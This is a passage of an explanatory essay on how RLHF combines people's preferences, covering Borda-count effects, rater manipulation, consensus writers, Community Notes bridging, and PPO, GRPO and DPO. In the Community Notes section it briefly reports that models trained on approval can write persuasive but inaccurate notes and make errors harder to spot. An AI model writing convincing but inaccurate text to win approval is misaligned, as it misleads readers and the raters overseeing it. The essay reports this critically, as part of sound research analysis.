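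Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee. With no limit on how far the generator may move from the reference model, its distortion is at least about k when k is large, roughly twice the unavoidable minimum. It is at most the square of that minimum, so no more than 6.4 at k = 5. With a limit on the KL divergence from the reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially with k.

The exponential case depends on a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the generator writes. In this case, most comparisons involve one popular answer that the reference model almost never produces. The other answers' scores then depend mainly on how they do against that answer, so they are a poor guide to which of the others people would prefer. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the compared answers come from the reference model itself. Using an off-the-shelf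 reward model may well create such a mismatch, because its raters compared other models' answers.

One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, uses no score. It looks for a generator whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other generator within the KL limit. Given answers A, B and C and no KL limit, that generator would always write A. In a Condorcet cycle, it would vary which answer it writes. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method achieves the minimum distortion regardless of which pairs the raters compare.

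The results of Gölz and colleagues also apply to Arena's Bradley–Terry ranking. The top model could in principle be much less useful to the average visitor than one below it, and the ranking depends on which models Arena compares with each other. Gölz and colleagues find that dependence concerning because Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. All these bounds describe worst cases, and typical losses could be far smaller.

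### Defences of the averaged score

Some common practices do make training follow the majority. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers collect several ratings of each comparison and keep only the majority verdict. A then wins all of its comparisons, B wins only against C, and A gets the top score. This method ranks answers by how many rivals they beat, which is known as Copeland's rule. Its drawback is that a 55–45 vote counts as much as a unanimous one.

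Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that standard training satisfies the majority axioms when a single rater labels each comparison. With one label per pair, there is no split vote to average, so the scores can match every label unless the labels form a cycle. But the majority for each pair may then be just that one rater. If a different random rater judges each pair in the example, A wins both of its comparisons only 30% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time, and the other 25% of cases are cycles. Reward models also average across similar prompts and answers, which would presumably bring back much of the Borda effect.

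Another defence is that B deserves to win. Nobody ranks it last, while 45 raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over the intense support of a narrower majority. That property seems attractive for a chatbot that must give everyone the same answer. If each step in a rater's ranking is worth one unit of utility, B also has the higher average, 1.45 compared with 1.10 for A.

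But the steps between ranks may not be equal. The 55 raters might strongly prefer A to B, while the other 45 barely distinguish the three. Critics also argue that the Borda count can favour a bland answer over a distinctive one that some people love and others hate. B's advantage still depends on how often C appears, so a developer who wants compromise answers should choose the comparison set with that in mind.

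A more basic objection is that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a generator can write almost anything. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that majority consistency has no clear equivalent for reward models, because they don't pick a single winner. Dong and colleagues add that a reward model's internal representation determines which answers count as different. A finer representation separates answers that a coarse one would merge even though people would distinguish them, but it exposes more cycles that no score can fit. In tests on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

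This is a good reason not to apply election theorems too literally, but the comparison set still matters. There is no official list of candidates, so the answers that happen to reach raters serve as one.

### Reasons to rate dishonestly

Under a Borda count, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. In the example, A's supporters already choose A at every opportunity, but they can also lower B's score by choosing C over B, even though they think B is better. If 36 of the 55 do this, B's average win rate falls from 0.725 to 0.545, and A wins with 0.55.

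If all 55 of A's supporters vote for C over B, B can no longer win. B's supporters prefer C to A, so they can respond by voting for C over B too. If just 11 of them do, C's average reaches 0.555, the top score, even though every rater actually prefers B to C.

Changing the voting rule wouldn't remove the problem entirely. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any rule that picks a single winner from at least three possible winners is open to such tactics unless one voter always decides.

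A rule can still limit how much a group gains by misreporting its preferences. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that a group's size should cap the probability it can win for its favourite answer this way. They prove that neither the Borda count nor the rule behind Nash learning provides such a cap. Under either rule, when two answers are nearly tied, an answer that goes from just under half the votes to just over half goes from never appearing to always appearing. They assume training with no KL penalty, and adding one would soften the jump.

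Picking a random rater and using their favourite answer would limit each group's influence to its share of the population, but pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to do this. Two populations can produce identical comparison results even when different numbers of people rank each answer first. Kim and colleagues instead estimate which population shares are consistent with the comparisons, and choose the generator's answers in roughly those proportions.

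This shows that people may have a reason to misreport, but it doesn't show that they do. Raters could use the tactic against B only if they knew which answers were competing, cared about the finished model and acted in large numbers. A contractor who sees a few anonymous answers and gets paid by the task has little reason to try. The risk seems greater where anyone can vote and some voters have a stake in the result, as on a public leaderboard.

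## Other ways to combine ratings: welfare functions and bridging

A single reward model combines people's ratings during training, so developers can end up using a Borda count without having chosen it. They can instead predict how each person would rate an answer, then combine the predictions with an explicit rule. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the developer would see that 55 people want A and 45 want B, and would have to decide how to handle the disagreement.

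Making a separate prediction for each person requires some information about that person. DeepMind's consensus writer uses a paragraph the person wrote, and Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, uses the person's past ratings.

### DeepMind's consensus writer

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained a model to write statements that a divided group could endorse. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, who worked in groups of four or five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then drafted consensus statements from these opinions.

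Participants rated each statement from 1 to 7, once for quality and once for how much they agreed with it. The researchers fine-tuned the writer on statements with an average quality rating of at least 6. They didn't select for agreement at this stage, because they wanted the writer to keep producing a range of positions.

The researchers trained the reward model on the agreement ratings. The model takes the question, one person's opinion and one statement, and outputs a score for how likely that person is to agree, so each statement is scored separately for each member of the group. For training, the researchers turned each person's ratings of six statements into pairwise comparisons. They dropped ties and excluded people who contradicted themselves when they saw the same statements again.

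For a new question, the writer drafts 16 statements and the reward model scores each one for every member. A formula combines the members' scores, and the system shows the statement with the highest combined score. This is best-of-n selection, which needs no reinforcement learning, so the developer can change the formula without retraining anything.

### From the average to the worst-off

The formula is a welfare function, a tool that economists use to turn individual well-being into one number for a group. Bakker and colleagues used a family of them with a single adjustable parameter, α:

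W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)).

Here n is the number of people and each u is one person's predicted agreement, which must be positive. A higher α makes low scores count for more. At α = 0, W is the ordinary average, the utilitarian choice. At α = 1, the exponent would require dividing by zero, so W is instead the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores). As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group. This is called the Rawlsian extreme, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how they treat the worst-off.

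Suppose Ann and Ben want lower speed limits and Cat doesn't.

| Statement | Ann | Ben | Cat | Average (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | Lowest score (α → ∞) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lower the limit everywhere | 7 | 7 | 2 | 5.33 | 4.61 | 2 |
| Lower it in towns | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5.00 | 4.76 | 3 |
| Lower it near schools | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 | 4.64 | 4 |

The first statement has the highest average, the second the highest geometric mean and the third the highest minimum score. Moving from the first to the third lowers Ann's and Ben's scores by two points each and raises Cat's by two. With the average, two people can outvote one, however strongly that person objects. Using the lowest score protects Cat, but it also gives a lot of power to anyone who dislikes nearly everything, because that person's score will usually be the lowest.

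The calculation assumes that Ann's 5 and Cat's 5 mean the same thing. Bakker and colleagues say they made this assumption for simplicity. Some rules depend on it more than others. If Cat's scores all rise by three points, to 5, 6 and 7, her order of preference stays the same. Choosing the statement with the highest average still gives the first statement, but choosing the one with the highest minimum score now gives the second. A reward model trained on comparisons can't determine the overall level of a person's scores, because it learns only the gaps between them. The researchers collected ratings on a common scale, but converting them to pairs discarded the overall levels.

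### How the statements did

More than 70% of the time, groups preferred the system's statements to those from a Chinchilla model that was only prompted. The system's advantage over the same fine-tuned model without the selection step was smaller but still significant.

Participants also compared the statements with the opinions of the other people in their group. They rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time, or about 60% of the time on topics unlike those in the training data. But the people who wrote those opinions were stating their own views, and their writing would have been harder to beat if they had been asked to write a compromise.

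The system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with on 40.8% of the questions that divided a group. A prompted model with no examples did so on 33.8%, so the special training wasn't necessary for much of the agreement.

To test whether the system was writing vague statements that would please any group, the researchers silently left some members' opinions out of the prompt. Those members agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. The statements therefore depended on the particular opinions in the prompt. This also means that a person whose opinion is missing gets a worse result, and a reader of the statement would have no way to know that an opinion was left out. Bakker and colleagues warn that somebody could present such a statement as unanimous when it isn't.

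The choice of welfare function made no reliable difference. In a separate experiment, the researchers selected statements to maximize the average score, the product of the scores (which gives the same ranking as the geometric mean) or the lowest score. None of the rules did best on its own measure, as each should have. The only clear difference was that statements chosen by average score had a higher lowest rating than those chosen to maximize the lowest score, the opposite of what would be expected.

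Bakker and colleagues suggest that statements with a high average already tend to please the strongest dissenter. Another possible reason is that sixteen drafts from the same writer seldom contain a trade-off as sharp as the one in the table. The lowest score also depends on the prediction for a single person, so an error in that prediction affects it more than it would affect an average. Uncertainty about the level of each person's scores would add to the problem. The rule can only matter if the candidates differ enough and the predictions are accurate enough to tell them apart.

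### The Habermas Machine

Several of the same researchers later built a system with a second round, in which people criticize the first statement and the system revises it. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., *Science*, 2024) tested it with 5,734 participants and compared it with human mediators, a harder comparison that the earlier study lacked.

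Participants preferred the AI's statements in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's summary of the study, *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. They found the AI's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but the two kinds of statement did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's. Groups were less divided after a discussion with the AI mediator, but people who only shared their opinions were not. The results were similar in a citizens' assembly whose members reflected the country's demographics.

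A 56% preference is a modest lead, but an AI mediator that only matched human ones would still be useful because it can serve many groups at once. It is unclear whether disagreement fell because people discovered views they already shared or because a well-written statement persuaded some of them to give way. Bakker and colleagues had already listed persuasion among the risks of such systems.

Critics have mostly questioned the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never said that discussion should be organized to end in consensus. Palomo Hernández objects that the training data, the target and the aggregation rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. A blog post from Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*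 accepts that the findings are statistically sound, but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Independent replications of the experiment are hard to find.

One answer to Volpe is that the system needn't aim for consensus. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that the system's statements could also record where a group disagrees, and that they should be proposals that participants can reject. An AI mediator saves a human mediator's time, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

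### Community Notes and the bridging formula

Community Notes began in 2021 as a way for users of X, then called Twitter, to add context to misleading posts. Contributors write short notes and rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if its score passes a threshold. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems.

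If the score were a simple average, the larger or busier political camp would decide which notes appeared. X uses bridging instead, an aggregation rule that favours notes approved by people who usually disagree. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
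- i_u, the rater intercept, is higher for a generous rater and lower for a strict one.
- f_u and f_n, the rater factor and note factor, describe viewpoints. Their product is positive when the note suits the rater's side and negative when it doesn't.
- i_n, the note intercept, is the approval left over after the other terms have explained what they can. It serves as the note's score.

The algorithm fits all these numbers together so that its predictions match the actual ratings. The factors come only from who has agreed with whom, and nobody labels the raters as left or right. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the rater factor lines up closely with politics in practice, with negative values on the left and positive ones on the right.

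Suppose μ is 0.4, every rater intercept is zero, and raters belong to two camps with factors of −1 and +1.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average rating in the −1 camp | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average rating in the +1 camp | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Simple average if 90% of raters are in the −1 camp | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Note factor | −0.4 | −0.05 |
| Note intercept | 0.10 | 0.35 |

For the partisan note, the formula predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.9 in the first camp and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.1 in the second. Ranking by the simple average puts this note first because one camp supplied most of the ratings. Ranking by the intercept puts the bridging note first, and would do so for camps of any size as long as each had enough raters.

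In this example, the intercept is the midpoint between the two camps' ratings, minus μ. A note rated 1.0 by one camp and 0.5 by the other would therefore tie with the bridging note. A high intercept still indicates approval from both sides because ratings can't exceed 1. An intercept of 0.4 requires a midpoint of 0.8, so neither camp's average can be below 0.6.

The number of ratings matters as well. The algorithm includes a penalty that pulls each note intercept towards zero, and Li and Bakker explain that the penalty stays the same size while the evidence from ratings accumulates. In a simplified version, a note whose ratings would justify an intercept of d gets

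d × n / (n + λ)

after n ratings, where λ is the strength of the penalty. If d is 0.4 and λ is 5, the note scores 0.20 after five ratings and 0.36 after 50. This guards against publishing a note on the word of a few people, but a good note that few people see may never appear.

### Corrections that one side rejects

Notes that pass the test have done well in studies. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, and another that found reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, but other people conducted both studies.

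Community Notes does much worse when missing notes are counted as failures. In October 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that the system had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Bridging may not explain all of these failures, since some posts may have had no proposed note or too few ratings.

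*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a case where both people and AI systems wrote notes, but none got through the rating process. Right-wing influencers had claimed that officials rigged the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, which the Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement all disputed. DiResta supports the consensus requirement in principle because it can win the trust of people who distrust professional fact-checkers. But she writes that well-supported corrections often don't appear on intensely partisan subjects.

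The note intercept measures whether both camps accept a note, not whether the note is true. When the camps dispute the facts, even a perfect prediction of the intercept would give a correct statement a low reward. This is the second kind of failure from the cough example, in which the prediction is right but the preference is a poor guide.

### Training a writer on community feedback

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed using these ratings to train the models that write notes, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various types of rater would rate a draft, and the system would use the note intercept calculated from those predictions as the reward. Unlike in standard RLHF, a generator couldn't earn a high reward by pleasing only the larger camp.

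The proposal also sets out what could go wrong:

- A model might learn to write notes that are persuasive but inaccurate. Helpfulness ratings don't track accuracy perfectly, and a capable model can assemble what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim.
- Notes might converge on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding unusual styles and ways of framing an issue.
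- AI systems might write far more notes than volunteers can rate, or write so many that people lose interest in contributing their own.

The first risk is a version of a problem Wen and colleagues found in question answering and code, where training on approval made errors harder to spot. Requiring approval from both camps would help against errors that only one side is inclined to believe, but would do little against a fabricated source that neither side checks. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI attack a note and another defend it in front of the raters.

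Since then, X's own team has trained a model on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues describe CN Grok, a version of Grok with extra training in researching and writing notes, based on "inputs about what people previously found helpful". They also trained a second Grok model to predict whether a note will reach helpful status, and the system discards drafts that seem unlikely to. This is close to the proposal, but it doesn't establish that anyone has used a predicted note intercept as the reward. The name "reinforcement learning from community feedback" can also mislead, because *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses it for training on citations, which reflect popularity and don't require agreement between people who usually disagree.

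CN Grok belongs to a larger system, the Community Writer, which in June 2026 produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed as helpful. Before the system writes a note, another model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful one, and the system skips most of the others in the largest feed. This saves raters' time, but it could also steer the system away from false claims that divide people, since those are the least likely to get a helpful note.

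### AI notes in the field

Li and Bakker tested an AI note writer that had not been trained on Community Notes. It used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with a set of instructions and web search results, and it published 1,614 notes on X over three months. The researchers used 108,169 ratings to compare these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

Raters of all political leanings gave the AI notes better ratings on average. After adjusting for differences between raters and between notes, the advantage was about 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1 among both neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. When the same person rated both kinds of note on one post, they gave them the same rating 71% of the time and preferred the AI note in 54% of the remaining cases.

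Raters more often credited AI notes than human notes with citing good sources, and less often called them argumentative or biased. They marked the two kinds as incorrect about equally often, so the AI's advantage seems to come more from sources and tone than from accuracy. The AI's main weakness was judging when a note was needed. Among people who found fault with a note, 37% said an AI note wasn't needed, often because it corrected a joke, compared with 26% for human notes.

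Despite their better ratings, only 13% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of the human ones. X gave the AI access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. The penalty on notes with few ratings lowered the AI notes' scores. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

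Ratings are even scarcer for Collaborative Notes, a feature that X introduced in February 2026. A language model drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the model revises the text. Unlike in reinforcement learning from community feedback, the feedback changes only the note, not the model. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May.

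| | Collaborative | AI only | Human only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reached helpful status | 1.8% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Median number of raters | 5 | 12 | 23 |

The final versions of the notes scored significantly higher than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions gained more. But according to Miller and colleagues, a note effectively needs ten ratings to reach helpful status. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, so most had little chance of reaching it, however good they were. The posts may also have been harder to write notes for, since 76.5% of them had no other note.

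The design makes the shortage worse because each revision counts as a new note, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings forward. They also found that the people who take part had made an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for raters of other notes, and had more polarized views. Suggestions from people with extreme rater factors were followed by smaller improvements.

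Rater overload was therefore a reasonable concern, and X now manages it by limiting AI-written notes. An AI writer can submit more notes a day if more of its earlier ones proved helpful. The Community Writer also deletes notes that it predicts will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Miller and colleagues report that it produced 52% of helpful notes using 22% of all ratings. But early deletion means that the first few raters can now get a note removed before most people have seen it.

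### Reward models for groups and individuals

Developers can also use separate predictions in ordinary preference training. One method fits a reward model for each group of raters and trains the generator to raise the average reward of whichever group is worst off. This applies the lowest-score rule from the speed-limit table to groups instead of people. Other methods maximize a welfare function across groups or describe people's preferences as a mixture of several typical reward models.

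Kim and colleagues object that to use these methods, developers generally need to know which group each rater belongs to, and they often don't. The choice of groups also affects the result. If a developer divides raters by age, a religious minority spread evenly across the age groups will never show up as the worst-off group. A very small group with extreme preferences can cause the opposite problem, because the generator might have to serve it even when that makes the results worse for everyone else.

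Low-rank reward models avoid fixed groups. They learn a few shared components, v₁ to v_K, and give each rater n a personal set of weights:

r_n(x, y) = w_n1 × v₁(x, y) + … + w_nK × v_K(x, y).

Suppose one component rewards detail and the other warmth. A rater with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give a detailed but cool answer (3 for detail, 1 for warmth) a score of 2.8, and a warm but brief one (1 and 3) a score of 1.2. A rater with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would score them 1.4 and 2.6, respectively. Real components rarely have such clear meanings. This approach is appealing because a new rater needs only a few new weights, and Freedman cites work suggesting that ten comparisons are enough to estimate them.

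Freedman uses these personal models as a jury. Each one ranks a set of candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. The main version uses instant-runoff voting, so adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't split the vote and change the outcome. To keep up with changing values, the developer recruits new people and estimates their weights without retraining the components. But if the new people care about something that no blend of the old components can express, their weights won't capture it. Freedman tested the method on simulated raters with values assigned to the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, so it isn't yet known how well such a jury would represent real people.

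A jury still produces one answer for everybody. If a company instead gives each user the answer that their own reward model scores highest, nobody has to compromise, but this personalization could entrench divisions. People would see answers that match their past ratings, and those answers would influence what they rated highly next. Törnberg and colleagues found that models trained separately on two political audiences disagreed far more often than models trained on both together, though the partisans were simulated.

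The objection is weaker for matters of taste. If Ann likes short answers and Ben likes long ones, giving each what they want harms nobody. The objection is strongest on political questions, where bridging tends to leave people without an answer and personalization would give each side its own answer.

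## How predicted preferences steer a generator

Whichever rule developers use to combine people's ratings, they then steer the generator with the resulting scores. Steering means making outputs with a high predicted preference more probable while limiting how far the generator moves from the reference model.

Steering adds no information about what people want. A better method gets more out of the score, whether or not the score is right.

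### The objective and its exact solution

Most steering methods pursue the same objective. For each prompt x, they look for the output probabilities that maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL divergence from the reference model.

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for output y, averaged over the outputs that the generator itself would produce, and β is the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution, which earlier researchers had derived:

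P_new(y | x) = P_reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each output's old probability by exp(r/β), so high-scoring outputs gain the most. The results no longer add up to 1, so the formula then divides each one by their sum, Z(x).

Suppose a generator has only three answers to the question about a cough.

| Answer | Score | Old probability | Old probability × exp(score) | New, β = 1 | New, β = 2 | New, β = 0.5 |
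|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coughs are usually harmless | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 18% | 33% | 4% |
| Try honey and rest | 1 | 30% | 0.82 | 29% | 32% | 16% |
| See a doctor | 2 | 20% | 1.48 | 53% | 35% | 80% |

At β = 1, Z is 0.50 + 0.82 + 1.48, or about 2.79. The average score rises from 0.70 to 1.35, and the KL divergence is 0.32 nats, so the objective is 1.03. A generator that always recommended a doctor would have an average score of 2, but its KL penalty would be 1.61, so its objective would be 0.39, lower than the unchanged generator's 0.70.

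The formula multiplies the odds between any two outputs by exp(score gap / β). An output the reference model would never produce keeps a probability of zero, however good it is. Two outputs with equal scores keep their old odds, so an excellent answer can stay rare because it was rare before. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generators, treats this as a flaw of anchoring to a mediocre reference model.

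β also affects how much of the raters' disagreement remains in the generator's output. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, A's Bradley–Terry score is 0.85 higher than B's. A generator that was equally likely to write either before fine-tuning would then write A 70% of the time at β = 1, matching the raters' split, and 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1. A low β can therefore make the generator write the majority's choice almost every time, which reduces variety.

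Nobody can apply the formula directly to a real generator, because calculating Z would mean scoring every possible output. The practical methods avoid this calculation.

### Best-of-n selection

The simplest method leaves the generator unchanged. It draws n outputs for a prompt, scores them all and shows the user the highest-scoring one. DeepMind's consensus writer used this method with 16 drafts.

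With four drafts in the cough example, the user would see the harmless-cough answer only if all four drafts gave it, which happens 6% of the time. The honey answer would appear 35% of the time and the advice to see a doctor 59%. Best-of-4 depends only on the order of the scores, so these percentages would stay the same if the top answer scored 100 instead of 2. The exact solution would then put almost all the probability on the top answer.

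Researchers commonly calculate how far best-of-n moves the output probabilities with the formula

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, about 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64. Each fourfold increase in drafts adds only a little over one nat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound and not the exact value. If a generator has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every output is so improbable that the same one rarely turns up twice among the n drafts. This is a reasonable assumption for long texts but not for one-word answers.

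The same paper shows that best-of-n can beat a single draft from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. In that case there are 17 independent drafts, including the single draft, and each is equally likely to be the best, so the single draft has a one-in-17 chance of winning. These are wins according to the reward model, and people may disagree with it.

Best-of-n performs well for such a simple method. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which it achieved a better balance between win rate and KL divergence than reinforcement learning did. Its drawback is that the model must generate n outputs for every prompt. In dialogue tests by Rafailov and colleagues, the gains levelled off at about 128 outputs, which would be far too many for most products. Developers can instead do the extra computation during training, by fine-tuning the generator to imitate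 its own best outputs, as Meta did with Llama 2.

### Reinforcement learning with PPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The generator produces many outputs, and developers adjust its parameters to make the high-scoring ones more likely. They use trial and error because they can't directly calculate which adjustment would raise a given text's score. A text generator picks whole tokens, so a small change in its parameters doesn't change the text slightly.

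The standard algorithm for this has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. In outline, it repeats four steps:

1. The generator writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the program subtracts the KL penalty.
3. A value model, trained alongside the generator, estimates the reward to expect from each point in the text. The difference between the actual and the expected reward is the advantage.
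4. The program makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

The value model prevents training from rewarding an answer just because its prompt was easy. If most answers to a prompt score about 5, an answer that scores 5 has an advantage close to zero.

PPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the generator. For each token, it calculates the ratio ρ between the new probability and the probability when the generator wrote the answer. It then maximizes the smaller of

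ρ × advantage and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage,

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10%. Raising it to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further earns nothing more. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, clipping takes away the incentive for a very large update. Clipping and the KL penalty do different jobs. Clipping restrains each update relative to the generator of a moment ago, while the KL penalty restrains the total distance from the reference model.

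PPO is demanding to run. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's work on summaries and listed more than 20 details that an implementation has to handle. They note that PPO typically needs three or four models in memory at once. For their largest generator, with 6.9 billion parameters, they had to move the reference and reward models out of GPU memory.

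Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, gives two reasons. The value model is usually about as large as the generator, and it is hard to train, because the reward model typically scores only the end of the text while the value model has to make a prediction at every token. GRPO instead draws a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group:

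advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the method then uses the same clipping as PPO. Comparing answers within a group suits reward models, since they are trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. But dividing by the standard deviation hides how much the answers differ. Scores of 2.01, 2.02, 2.02 and 2.03 give the same advantages, so a trivial difference, or noise in the reward model, can change the generator as much as a real difference.

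GRPO saves memory but needs several answers to each prompt, and DeepSeekMath's training used 64. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon took the method beyond mathematics and used it to train a general chat model. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits GRPO with bringing the model closer to human preferences. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, still associated GRPO mainly with reasoning tasks. For preference training they listed PPO, a simpler related method called REINFORCE, and direct preference optimization, and concluded that no algorithm is best for every task.

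### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by taking the exact solution for the best generator under a given score and rearranging it to find the score that would make a given generator the best one.

Taking the logarithm of the solution and rearranging it gives

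r(x, y) = β × ln(P_new(y | x) / P_reference(y | x)) + β × ln Z(x).

The last term still contains the sum over all outputs that nobody can calculate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for any two answers to that prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, and in the gap this term cancels out:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β × ln(P_new(A | x) / P_reference(A | x)) − β × ln(P_new(B | x) / P_reference(B | x)).

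Every term on the right comes from the generator and the reference model. The cough example confirms the result. At β = 1, the probability of recommending a doctor rose from 20% to 53%, a log ratio of 0.97, and the probability of calling coughs harmless fell from 50% to 18%, a log ratio of −1.03. The log ratios differ by 2, as the original scores did.

DPO then puts this expression into the ordinary reward-model loss:

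loss = −ln σ(log-ratio term for the chosen answer − log-ratio term for the rejected answer).

Minimizing the loss raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Comparisons that the generator already orders correctly have little effect. If its implied scores favour the chosen answer by 3, the comparison gets a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.95 if they favour the rejected answer by 3. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the generator degenerated.

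The loss depends only on how the chosen answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less probable. If the chosen answer drops from 1% to 0.5% and the rejected one from 1% to 0.01%, the loss falls, even though the probability taken from both has gone to answers that nobody compared.

DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, but it still fits one Bradley–Terry score to everybody's pooled comparisons and builds that score into the generator's probabilities. In the earlier example, 55 of 100 raters ranked answer A first, but the best-fitting scores were 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. Suppose the reference model gives the three answers equal probability. With β = 1 and enough data, DPO would train the generator to write B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%. The effects of the choice of raters and their shared biases carry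 over in the same way. The pooling may be harder to notice than with a reward model because the developer has no separate score to inspect, although it can be recovered from the generator's and reference model's probabilities.

In the original tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. These results made DPO popular, and Huang and colleagues list Mixtral 8x7B among the larger models trained with it. But DPO's inventors ran these tests themselves, and their dialogue test used best-of-128 as a substitute for PPO because they had no working PPO model.

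DPO also depends more on where its comparisons come from. The derivation assumes that raters compared outputs from the reference model, but developers often use public datasets of other models' answers. Rafailov and colleagues reduce the mismatch by first training the reference model to imitate the preferred answers.

### How image generators differ

An image generator usually starts with random noise and removes it in steps. In the version called flow matching, training blends a real image with noise,

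blend = (1 − t) × image + t × noise,

where t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). A network learns to predict the direction from image to noise. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in the opposite direction, 40 by default for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The early steps settle the layout, and the later ones add texture and colour. The older diffusion models work similarly but usually add a little fresh randomness at each step.

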